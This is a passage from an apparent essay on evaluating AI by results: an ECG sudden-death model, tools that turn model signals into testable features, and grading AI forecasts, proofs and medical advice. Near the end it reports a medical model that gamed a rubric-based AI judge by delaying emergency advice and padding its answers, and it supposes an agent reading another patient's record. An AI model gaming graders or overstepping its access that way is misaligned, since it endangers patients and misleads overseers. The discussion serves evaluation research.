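| High-risk by the model, ejection fraction normal or unknown | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Reduced ejection fraction, not high-risk by the model | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Both | 0.3% | 10.7% |

The 7.0% has a confidence interval of 4.9% to 9.5%. The interval is wide because only 143 patients in the lockbox died suddenly within a year of an ECG, and its lower end is 4.9% because of the rule for choosing the group. Another comparison avoids this rule by using the top 1.9% of ECGs, to match the number with a reduced ejection fraction. The rate is then 7.3% in the top group and 4.6% in the group with a reduced ejection fraction (p = 0.03).

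Patients flagged by both the model and a reduced ejection fraction had the highest rate of sudden death, so each measure adds information to the other. But by these figures, only about a quarter of the ECGs that preceded a sudden death were in the model's high-risk group, and only about 15% were in the reduced ejection fraction group.

The most quoted result is that 86.1% of the model's high-risk group did not have a known reduced ejection fraction. Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*, describes these as patients the marker failed to identify. But many of them may never have had the ultrasound that measures ejection fraction, which was available for only 22.5% of the sample. High-risk patients whose ejection fraction was measured and normal also died suddenly at a rate of 6.4%, which is better evidence that the model detects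 something the ultrasound misses.

Cardiologists may already have known about some of these patients. Of the lockbox ECGs that preceded a sudden death, 46% came from patients already diagnosed with heart failure or heart muscle disease. People with no obvious risk factor, such as a previous heart attack, accounted for 41% of the deaths, and they would benefit most from a new warning.

The researchers also compared the model, which had an AUC of 0.872, with a standard American ten-year risk score for heart disease (0.697) and an earlier ECG network (0.655). Neither of these was designed to predict sudden death within a year. But the risk score includes age and sex, so those alone are unlikely to explain the model's higher AUC.

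### Testing the death certificates

Death certificates can record a fatal stroke or lung failure as a sudden cardiac death. A model trained on them might flag people whom a defibrillator could not save. Past studies have found different rates of such errors, so Obermeyer and colleagues tested the model on other outcomes without retraining it.

The first was a recorded episode of ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation. In Sweden, the model predicted one within a year with an AUC of only 0.717, but the AUC was 0.822 in 251,858 ECGs from a San Diego health system. Among the 2.2% of American ECGs with the highest predicted risk, 29.1% preceded a recorded episode, compared with 3.8% overall. The American ECGs came from a different manufacturer's system, so the model cannot have relied only on peculiarities of the Swedish equipment.

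The American data, however, have a selective-labels problem. These rhythms often stop on their own, and a hospital records one only if it is monitoring the patient at the time. Doctors tend to monitor patients they are worried about, so a network that detects known heart disease could score well partly by predicting whom they will monitor.

The second test used a Taiwanese hospital's registry of cardiac arrests. Staff had investigated each case using medical records and interviews with families and ambulance crews, and attributed 96 of the 257 arrests to a dangerous heart rhythm. The researchers compared each patient's most recent ECG from at least two days before the emergency (typically about a year before) with ECGs from 4,011 other emergency patients. The AUC for arrests attributed to a dangerous heart rhythm was 0.767 (0.706 to 0.823).

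The other 161 arrests had causes such as lung or brain disease and served as a placebo test. If the model merely recognised very ill people, it should have predicted these arrests too, but its AUC for them was 0.582 (0.529 to 0.636), slightly better than guessing and significantly worse than 0.767. The result also suggests that the model did not rely on some care-process signals, because evidence of bedside care should have helped it predict both kinds of arrest.

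The placebo test does not show whether the model detects dangerous rhythms or heart disease in general, because people whose arrests began in the lungs or brain probably had less heart disease. The test also covers only sudden arrests, so it does not show whether the model flags people who will die slowly.

### The referees' objections

*Nature* published a *Peer Review File* containing the referees' reports and the researchers' replies about the first version of the model. One referee called the American and Taiwanese tests "forced", because the patients and outcomes were so different from those in Sweden, and suggested moving or removing them. Obermeyer and colleagues added warnings but kept the tests. They argued that no definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect, so a model is more convincing if it predicts deaths under several imperfect definitions than under only one.

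The same referee asked why the model did better in America than in Sweden, where it had been trained. The researchers replied that American hospitals have financial incentives to record dangerous rhythms, and that risk varies more among American patients, which makes them easier to rank. In the published article, among patients with the same predicted risk, Americans were six times as likely as Swedes to have a dangerous rhythm on record.

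The second referee asked how a hospital elsewhere could choose a cut-off without knowing how risk was distributed among its patients. In response, the researchers applied the Swedish cut-off to the American data. The first version of the model classified 22.6% of American ECGs as high-risk, and they attributed this mainly to differences between the populations. The retrained model classified 3.4% of the same number of ECGs as high-risk, so most of the original difference must have come from the model. A hospital would need to check the cut-off on its own patients before relying on it.

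Both referees wanted other measures besides the AUC because sudden death is rare. A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when the outcome is rare, although rarity does not distort the AUC. Some of the measures they requested are even less informative. The first version had an accuracy of 97.9%, but a model that flagged nobody would have been right 99.5% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.005, the same as for giving everyone the average risk. Average precision was more useful, at 0.04 compared with 0.005 for random flagging.

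The second referee also noticed that recorded rhythms made up a smaller share of events among the riskiest Swedish patients. This could mean that more of their deaths had causes a defibrillator cannot treat. The researchers suggested instead that these patients often died before anyone could record the rhythm. In their simulation, a drop of about 10% in testing among the riskiest tenth of patients produced the same pattern. This makes their explanation plausible but doesn't establish which of the two is right.

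The researchers published their code but not the trained network, because they were unsure how European privacy law would apply to it. Other teams therefore cannot test the same model on their own patients. Both sets of outside data also came from organizations that Obermeyer co-founded. Dandelion Health supplied the American records, and Nightingale Open Science hosts the Taiwanese ones.

### Whether defibrillators would help

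Some patients in the lockbox already had defibrillators, so the researchers could compare their deaths with those of similar patients. They fitted this regression, which also adjusted for age and sex:

risk of death = a + b × high-risk + c × defibrillator + d × (high-risk × defibrillator)

High-risk and defibrillator are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. For sudden death, the coefficients in percentage points are a = 0.45, b = 6.39, c = −0.19 and d = −3.62. If the two effects added up, high-risk patients with a defibrillator would have a risk of 6.65% (a + b + c). Including d, their actual risk was about 3.0%, or 54% lower.

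| Patients with a defibrillator | Cause of death | Expected within a year | Difference from expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk by the model | Sudden cardiac | 6.7% | −3.6 points (54% lower) |
| Reduced ejection fraction | Sudden cardiac | 4.4% | −3.0 points (67% lower) |
| High-risk by the model | Any | 32.4% | −12.6 points (39% lower) |
| Reduced ejection fraction | Any | 11.5% | −0.5 points (5% lower, not significant) |

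Doctors did not choose these patients at random, so the differences may not be effects of the device. As a check, Obermeyer and colleagues compared their figure for patients with reduced ejection fraction, 67%, with randomized trials, in which defibrillators cut sudden deaths by 50% to 88%.

The figures for death from any cause are less reassuring. A defibrillator stops dangerous rhythms, so it should reduce all deaths by about as much as it reduces sudden ones. In high-risk patients, the overall death rate was 12.6 percentage points lower than expected, but the rate of sudden death was only 3.6 points lower. The certificates may have missed some deaths from dangerous rhythms, such as those after a longer hospital stay. But doctors are also less likely to offer the operation to someone who is dying of another illness, which would make patients with defibrillators look healthier even if the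 device had no effect. This selection could also exaggerate the reduction in sudden deaths.

The regression also implies that, among patients without a defibrillator, about 36% of the high-risk group die within a year, compared with about 15% of those with a reduced ejection fraction. Sudden cardiac deaths make up roughly a fifth of deaths in the first group and nearly a third in the second. So although the model finds people with a higher risk of sudden death, many of them are very ill in other ways, and a defibrillator might not extend their lives much.

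### What is missing before clinical use

Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist who directs a centre for cardiac arrest prevention in Los Angeles and was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that "much more research" was needed before doctors could use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators. Chugh's group had earlier trained an ECG model on 1,796 sudden deaths in and around Portland, Oregon, and tested it on 714 more in California (Holmstrom, Chugh and colleagues (2024), *An ECG-based artificial intelligence model for assessment of sudden cardiac death risk*). That study included far more deaths than the 143 in the Swedish lockbox, and the researchers identified the deaths as they occurred. But because they selected the comparison patients separately, the study cannot directly measure what share of flagged people die each year.

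Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) tells primary care doctors that the findings should not yet change their practice, and calls for randomized trials and for testing the model on new patients. Obermeyer and colleagues also say a randomized trial will be crucial, because many promising markers have failed to identify patients who benefit from a defibrillator. Obermeyer advises against getting a defibrillator based on the model alone, and suggests using the model to decide who needs further tests.

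Obermeyer's team has begun working with the American health system Providence and a heart institute in Montana. According to HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026), doctors will notify patients with high-risk ECGs and offer them a patch that monitors the heart continuously. If doctors also give patches to some low-risk patients, they can compare how often dangerous rhythms occur in each group, and the comparison won't depend on whom doctors would normally monitor. Researchers would still have to assign defibrillators at random to find out whether the devices help high-risk patients live longer.

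## Turning a model's signal into a hypothesis that experts can test

A high score from the sudden-death model indicates that a patient may be in danger, but not what is wrong with the heart. If researchers could work out which feature of the ECG raises the score, cardiologists could look for it themselves, and other teams could test it without the model.

### What a heatmap leaves out

The usual tool for turning a model's signal into a testable hypothesis is a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Heatmaps highlighted the joint in the knee-pain study and often the heart and aorta in the chest X-ray study, but nobody could identify the sign in the knee.

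*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates the limits of heatmaps with the example of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. A heatmap might highlight the cat's whiskers, but it would not show whether longer or shorter whiskers would make the cat look more like a dog. When Ludwig and Mullainathan made a heatmap for a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, it highlighted almost the entire face, because age affects nearly every part of it.

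A heatmap of an ECG has the same limits. It can mark the end of a wave, but a cardiologist would still not know whether the wave was too tall, too late or the wrong shape.

### Changing a low-risk trace into a high-risk one

Obermeyer and colleagues therefore trained a second network to draw heartbeats. According to the podcast Code & Cure, it was a variational autoencoder. In this kind of network, an encoder compresses a heartbeat into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns such a list back into a heartbeat. After training, a small change to the list gives a slightly different but still realistic heartbeat.

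The researchers then combined the two networks:

1. Take a real ECG from a low-risk patient and encode it.
2. Calculate which small change to the list would raise the risk model's score fastest.
3. Make that change and decode the new list into a heartbeat.
4. Repeat until the score is high.

A step of this kind can be written as

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + η ∇R(D(zₖ))

Here zₖ is the list after k steps, D is the decoder, R is the risk model's score and η is a small constant. The gradient ∇ means the same as in TD-Gammon's learning rule, but here both networks stay fixed and only the list changes.

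Changing the voltages directly would be simpler, but the score might then rise because of tiny alterations that no real heart produces. Ludwig and Mullainathan had this problem when they changed the pixels of a face directly to raise its predicted age, and the result no longer looked like a face.

The method produces a series of ECG traces that differ mainly in whatever affects the score. Two real patients would also differ in age, build and many other respects, so anyone comparing their ECGs could easily pick out an irrelevant difference.

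### The slurred wave in lead aVL

Cardiologists already knew many of the changes, including a shift in the heart's electrical axis, the main direction in which its signal travels. This is reassuring, because a method that missed the known signs would be unreliable for finding new ones.

One change was new: in high-risk traces, the line was slurred where it would normally fall sharply. The slurring appeared in aVL, one of the ECG's 12 leads, or angles, which records the heart from the direction of the left shoulder. Patient Care Online places it at the end of the R wave, the tall spike that appears when the main pumping chambers activate.

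The researchers measured the slurring in two ways. The first difference is the change in voltage from one reading to the next, so it is large where the line is steep. The second difference is the change in that steepness, so it is large where the line bends sharply. If four successive readings in a crisp wave are 0.50, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05 millivolts, the largest drop between readings is 0.20. If the readings in a slurred wave are 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, every drop is 0.10, so the line does not bend.

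A referee pointed out that this pattern often accompanies left anterior fascicular block, a known fault in the heart's electrical conduction that also shifts the axis. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers replied with a regression that adjusted for the axis, heart rate and standard ECG intervals. When the first difference in aVL was one standard deviation smaller, the risk of sudden death within a year was 0.10 percentage points higher, which is about a fifth of the average risk of 0.52%. A one-standard-deviation change in the axis was associated with a difference of 0.08 percentage points.

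The second difference did less well. In aVL, it was not significantly related to sudden death after the same adjustment, and in three other leads the relationship ran in the opposite direction. The slurring therefore appears to add information to the known signs, but most of the evidence comes from one of the two measurements. (All these figures come from the first version of the study.)

### Whether one lead could matter so much

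Another referee was surprised that changes in a single lead were so strongly associated with the model's performance, and asked whether the result was repeatable. The researchers replied that they had run the procedure several times and that lead aVL had consistently shown the most visible change. They also trained 12 new networks, each on only one lead.

The single-lead networks had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the 12-lead network. The aVL network's AUC was 0.79, lower than eight of the others. Among the 1.8% of ECGs it ranked as riskiest, 3.0% preceded a sudden death within a year, about half the 12-lead network's 6.1%. Only one other lead did worse on this measure. So the lead in which people could most easily see the change was one of the least useful for prediction.

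The two simple measurements were not specific to aVL either. Each had an AUC of 0.58 in aVL, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 in lead III. The researchers wrote that this had challenged their expectations, and they suggested that the measurements reflect a diffuse process in the heart muscle.

The spread across leads is weaker evidence for a diffuse process than it may seem. All 12 leads record the same heart, and ECG machines calculate four of them, including aVL, from two others. A fault in one small area could therefore affect many leads.

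### The possible link to scarring

Scientific American reports that heart MRIs from some of the high-risk patients showed subtle, diffuse fibrosis, a form of scarring that can interfere with electrical signals. A signal that breaks up as it passes through scarred muscle could produce a slurred wave and could also set off a dangerous rhythm.

Obermeyer calls the link preliminary, because nobody has confirmed it with biopsies. Fibrosis is also common in people with heart disease, so finding it in high-risk patients does not show that it is linked to the slurring. A stronger test would compare fibrosis in patients with and without slurred waves who are of similar age and have similar heart disease.

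### Facial features that predict judges' decisions

Ludwig and Mullainathan used a similar method to study why American judges jail some defendants before trial and release others. They trained their network to predict the judges' decisions. These are expert labels, but they suited the study because the researchers wanted to learn about the judges rather than predict crime.

The data came from arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed 23% of defendants. In 9,604 held-out cases, a network that received only the defendant's mug shot predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.625. Adding the charge, criminal record, age and sex raised the AUC to 0.780. Together, the defendants' age, sex, race and skin tone, four facial traits from earlier psychology research, and people's own guesses explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions.

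The researchers then generated pairs of artificial mug shots that showed nearly the same face but had different predicted chances of jail, such as 13% and 41%. They paid 54 people to look at 50 pairs each and guess which face had the higher predicted chance, with feedback after each answer. The researchers did not interpret the pairs themselves because they might have seen whatever they expected to see. The participants began at close to chance and were right 67% of the time after 30 pairs. Other participants, shown pairs of real mug shots, had correctly guessed whom the judge had jailed only 51% of the time, even after practice.

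When asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40% of participants described how well-groomed the person looked. A separate group of 343 people then rated the real mug shots for grooming. Judges had jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter.

To find another feature, the researchers trained a new network on pairs of jailed and released defendants with equal grooming scores, so that it could not rely on grooming to tell them apart. About 22% of the comments from new participants described a heavier or fuller face. Judges had jailed the quarter of defendants with the heaviest faces at a rate 7 percentage points lower than the quarter with the thinnest faces. By comparison, the gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was 4.8 points.

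The researchers also asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society to predict decisions from real mug shots. On these 360 predictions, the staff did about as well as the network, and each had an R² of 0.017. Combining their predictions gave an R² of 0.034, almost exactly the sum of the two, so the staff and the network were using largely different information. A few of the staff mentioned grooming, and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

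Finally, the researchers ran an experiment in which they randomly altered the grooming or fullness of artificial faces and asked people to decide as if they were the judge. Participants chose jail more often for defendants who looked less groomed or thinner-faced. Random assignment shows that the altered images caused the difference, but the participants were not judges and their decisions were hypothetical.

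### Fat cells beside colon tumours

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 27,300 slides from 3,652 cases to predict death from colorectal cancer. In two other sets of patients, its AUCs for five-year survival were 0.70 and 0.69, and its predictions added information beyond nine features that doctors already record.

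To find out what the network was responding to, the researchers used real tissue instead of generated images. They had another network sort small patches of the slides into groups that looked alike, then checked which groups were most common in patients with high risk scores. The mix of groups explained 73% to 80% of the variation in the scores, while known features such as tumour stage and grade explained 18%. The group most strongly linked to high scores showed clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to fat. People who had learned what to look for recognised these patches with 87% to 95.5% accuracy.

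Pathologists then tested the feature without the model. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio and colleagues, 2023), two pathologists scored slides from 258 Italian patients. Patients with the feature died at 1.55 times the rate of the others after adjustment for tumour stage (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). The pathologists agreed in 90% of cases on whether the feature was widespread.

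Other pathologists had independently observed a similar sign, and *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the one found by deep learning. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, a study of more than 4,000 patients, found that direct contact between tumour and fat cells was also more common in patients a model had classed as high-risk. The feature is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network or one hospital's slides. But the model's scores also rose with known danger signs, such as spread to the lymph nodes, so fat contact is only one of several things the scores reflect.

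It is also hard to know whether pathologists are scoring exactly what the network used. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* found a related pattern of inflamed fat, but warns that a group of similar patches may mix several features, so a single definition may not fit them all.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023) searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that human experts lack. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess much as AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go.

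The researchers represented each concept as a direction in the lists of numbers that the network calculates for each position. They looked for directions that separated the sequences of moves AlphaZero's search selected from those it rejected. They kept only concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker network could learn from examples.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. All four improved. Since AlphaZero's moves counted as the correct answers, the test measured agreement with the program. That is a better standard than agreement with human experts, because AlphaZero plays better than they do, but the study did not show that the grandmasters went on to win more games. The study also had only four players, and practice with unusual positions could explain some of the improvement.

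### From a signal to a tested hypothesis

Before doctors or other experts can rely on a signal, people must be able to see it, describe it and measure it consistently. It must also predict the outcome in new data, have a cause that researchers understand, and lead to better results when someone acts on it.

| Test | Slurred wave in aVL | Fat beside colon tumours | Grooming and heavy face | Chess concepts |
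|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in example positions |
| Named | Yes, by the researchers | Yes | Yes, by independent viewers | Taught by example instead |
| Measurable by people | Calculated with a formula | Yes, with 90% agreement on widespread cases | Yes, by independent raters | Grandmasters learned to find the moves |
| Predictive in new data | In Swedish patients | Yes, in another country | In held-out cases from the same county | In new positions, judged by AlphaZero's moves |
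| Tied to a mechanism | Fibrosis suspected | Not established | Supported by an experiment, but not with judges | Not tested |
| Useful when acted on | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested in games |

The colon feature has the best evidence as a predictor, because pathologists scored it themselves in patients from another hospital. The slurred wave has a more specific proposed cause but weaker evidence that it predicts deaths outside Sweden. Testing whether it does should be fairly easy, because anyone can calculate the first and second differences from an ordinary digital ECG without the risk model. The signal in the knee X-rays has not passed even the first test.

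### How much of the model's skill a readable feature captures

A feature that people can name may be only a small part of what a model uses. In aVL, the simple measurements had an AUC of 0.58 and the full model had 0.84, so the measurements achieved less than a quarter of the full model's improvement over guessing (0.5). Obermeyer and colleagues say the measurements are meant to suggest ideas about physiology, not to replace the model.

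In the faces example, too, grooming and a heavy face together explained only 0.6% of the variation in judges' decisions, while the network explained 3.3%. Combined with all the known features, they explained only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Repeating the procedure could reveal more features, but some of the remaining signal may consist of many small effects that have no simple description.

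A generated image can also show only what the generator has learned to draw. If the generator never learned to reproduce a rare feature of a heartbeat, the altered traces won't show it, even if the risk model depends heavily on it.

### A good story about a shortcut

A more serious danger is that the feature is real but its explanation is wrong. The altered traces show whatever raises the model's score, including any care-process signal the model relies on. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that if places with different detention rates also photographed defendants against different backgrounds, the background in their images could change along with the face.

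The slurred wave could have a similar explanation. ECG machines use filters to remove electrical noise, and a strong filter also smooths sharp waves. If a hospital used stronger filters on wards with sicker patients, slurred waves would predict death there even if the patients' hearts conducted normally. A cardiologist who saw those traces might still suspect fibrosis, because it could produce the same shape.

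The full model's success on American ECGs from a different manufacturer makes the filter explanation less likely, but the model uses much more than the slurring. A direct test would compare patients whose ECGs came from the same machine with the same filter settings. If those with slurred waves still died suddenly more often, the filter could not explain the difference.

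## Grading general-purpose AI by results when experts cannot check its answers

Obermeyer's team could grade its ECG model without understanding the slurred wave, because it could count deaths. Grading by results might also work for general-purpose AI, whose proofs, forecasts and medical advice are often hard for people to check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human graders may need a model's help to find errors on expert-level tasks. These graders may not recognise an answer better than their own, but they can still see whether a predicted event happened.

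### Five premises

The argument is that people can evaluate a system more capable than themselves by comparing its answers with later results. It depends on five premises:

1. Someone can observe the result.
2. The result arrives soon enough to affect how people train or use the system.
3. It measures what people care about, which cost failed to do when it stood in for illness.
4. People can credit it to the answer, rather than to luck or to someone else's actions.
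5. The system cannot get a good result by gaming the measure, for example by finding a leaked answer.

Go comes close to meeting all five. Other tasks meet them to very different degrees.

| Premise | Computer-checked proof | Forecast of a dated event | Prediction of an experiment | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Yes | Yes, with a clear rule for settling the question | If someone runs the experiment and reports it | Only for patients whom someone follows up |
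| In time | Usually at once | After days, months or years | At once if the result exists but is secret | Often after years |
| Measures what matters | If the formal statement matches the question | For short, well-defined questions | If the measurement is sound | Often only through a proxy |
| Credited to the answer | Yes | Over many forecasts | Over many predictions | With a comparison group |
| Hard to game | Yes | If nothing leaks | If nothing leaks | Not if a judge or proxy replaces the outcome |

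### Computer-checked proofs

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so people can know that the proof is valid without understanding it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of checking the purest case of built-in verification, because no person or language model has to judge the answer.

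People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes "numbers" instead of "primes" in the formal version. A system could prove that in one line, and the proof assistant would accept it. Reading a statement is usually far easier than checking a long proof, so experts can still do this check.

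### Forecasts of dated events

A forecasting question needs a rule that determines its answer. One question in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%. An official release on August 13 determines the answer.

Waiting for such releases slows research, so the researchers asked AI agents 287 questions as if the date were July 1, 2026, and let them read only what had appeared before then. The answers can be scored immediately, but the pages the agents read may reveal later information. A screening model withheld 16% of 302,561 web pages. When the researchers had it review 3,087 pages again with more effort, it found 14 it had let through that revealed later information.

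A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, because a model that gives an event an 80% chance may be right even if the event doesn't happen. Averaged over many questions, the Brier score rewards probabilities that are both accurate and decisive.

The most direct comparison of AI with people comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), and it was down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

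ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the best AI's error on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms about 50% higher than the superforecasters'. By July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on those questions.

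The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 on different questions from the AI systems, so ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes another objection, that with several systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass by chance. Its publisher, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. The Metaculus comparison has no such gap in time and also shows AI and human forecasters nearly level. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete.

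A model can also get a good Brier score by copying the price on a prediction market, which is itself a forecast. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) applies the test for added information, using the market in place of the expert, and reports that models added almost nothing while superforecasters added much more. The paper is a preprint that predates the July results, and its human data come from a single round. In the test with past dates, the researchers blocked prediction-market sites and the leading agents still matched the market consensus on 54 questions, so copying is unlikely to explain that result. But on about a quarter of all 287 questions, the agents did worse on average than someone who answered 50% every time.

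These scores mostly cover events that don't depend on what the forecaster's client does. Someone choosing a policy needs a conditional forecast, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, and lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are hard to grade because only one of the two futures happens, just as a doctor can see how a patient does with a treatment or without it, but not both.

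### Predictions of experimental results

Researchers can grade a prediction immediately if the experiment is finished but its result is still hidden from the AI. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rank real laboratory experiments by their predicted results, for example 13 chemical reactions that differed only in one additive. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random rankings average 0.

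Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average on the 100 public tasks, 0.478. This is an estimate adjusted for difficulty, because the model's safety filter stopped it on 56 tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.431. The averages also depend on how the researchers chose the tasks. They picked most of them partly for difficulty, which they judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot.

Another 16 tasks used unpublished experiments, which no model could have seen in training or found online. Nearly all the agents beat random ranking on these, but their skill varied widely between tasks. They were almost perfect at ranking battery electrolytes by how well the electrolytes conduct ions, scoring 0.89 to 0.95, but scored only −0.55 to 0.07 when ranking them by the range of voltages they can withstand. An expert could not have foreseen the low voltage scores from the agents' success with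 conductivity.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, also graded AI forecasts against results, using studies whose plans were public before their results. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that predicted the average effect in the other papers. The model's average squared error was about 39% lower than the benchmark's.

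Vivalt could grade only the questions that the published papers answered. Models wrote 14,103 questions from the plans of 39 studies, and 1,459 passed the checks, so researchers' decisions about what to report partly determined which forecasts counted, which is another form of selective labels. Vivalt's result is also more encouraging than some from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models read a series of published results and estimated the chance that a hypothesis was true. Without special training, even frontier models did about as well as always giving the base rate. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) adds that most evidence on predicting behavioural experiments comes from online studies with text-based treatments, or from correlations pooled across many studies, which may be a poor guide to a particular field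 trial.

The comparison between these models and the best human predictors is much less clear than it is for forecasts. Vivalt used statistical benchmarks, not human forecasters, and we cannot tell from a correlation of 0.478 alone whether a chemist would do better. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at a related skill, proposing machine-learning experiments. It also tests how well models predict the scores of 1,173 such experiments, but compares their errors with those of simple rules, not with human predictions.

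Experimental results are also noisy. *TasteVal* reports that scores varied so much between repeats of the same machine-learning experiments that even a perfect predictor would have an average error of at least 0.211 on its scale. Always predicting the best score so far gave an average error of 0.561. A measurement can also be wrong altogether. Ding and colleagues mention a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

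### Medical advice graded by physicians, AI judges and patient outcomes

A surgical risk calculator and a language model can both advise a patient, but only the calculator's output is easy to grade. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculator built from the records of 1,414,006 surgical patients. Its developers could check every prediction because hospitals had recorded who died or had complications. A language model's written advice is harder to grade because it has no single correct version to be compared with.

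Developers therefore ask physicians to review the text, but physicians disagree about it, as they do about X-rays. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. Physicians also cannot review all the text, since one company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. So developers increasingly use AI judges, which are language models that grade another model's text against written criteria.

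AI judges are bad at detecting omissions. Across eight designs, they detected added or altered facts well but could hardly tell a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. A judge may therefore pass a note that omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. In a test of advice software for children's doctors, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians, so adding more judges would not have solved the problem.

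The damage grows when developers train a model on a judge's scores. In one study, the score was the sum of points for each item on a list. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and made up the points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's, as measured by physicians' criteria not used in training.

Kaul and Khurshid attribute the problem to training. Doctors spend years in hospitals watching how their patients respond to treatment, but most medical language models learn from publications, guidelines and exam questions. Among the general medical models in their survey, only some small models were trained on treatments together with their outcomes, and those read coded events in health records rather than text. They want medical AI to eventually help write clinical guidelines, and a model that has learned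 only to repeat guidelines cannot do that.

Adding patients' outcomes to the data isn't enough to show whether the advice helped. A patient may ignore the advice, or recover because a doctor overruled it, and sicker patients may ask for more advice. As with hormone therapy, a randomized trial would give a fairer comparison, but it could measure only the effect of having access to the advice, not the effect of any particular answer.

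For low-risk changes, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that independent clinicians compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which. For high-risk changes, they recommend a more demanding prospective test in normal care. The clinicians' comparison still measures expert opinion, but it prevents a judge from approving a change that its own scores produced.

### Rewarding results or rewarding reasoning

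Developers can reward a model because its answer led to a good result, or because a person or another model considers its reasoning sound.

The best evidence for rewarding results comes from mathematics and programming. Yang and colleagues attribute substantial gains there to automatic checks, which can grade large numbers of attempts without anyone reading them. Records of past results can also teach a model to judge new ideas. For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), researchers collected 11,488 pairs of competing ideas and trained small models to pick the one that had scored better on a public benchmark. One model's accuracy rose from 20% to 77%, and such models could outperform frontier models. (Guessing would give 50%, so the untrained model probably often failed to give a usable answer, and part of the gain may come from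 learning to give one.)

When a model is rewarded for its reasoning, the limits of whoever grades that reasoning affect its training again. For example, the medical model that postponed its emergency advice had learned to satisfy criteria that seemed sensible to the people who wrote them.

Critics argue that grading by results rewards whatever produces the recorded result. One example from 2026 is the mammography model that appeared to predict cancer largely from the date of the image, which no score on the original outcome data would have exposed. A good result can also follow dangerous conduct. An AI agent might reach the right diagnosis after opening another patient's record. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that judges see an agent's actions as well as its answer.

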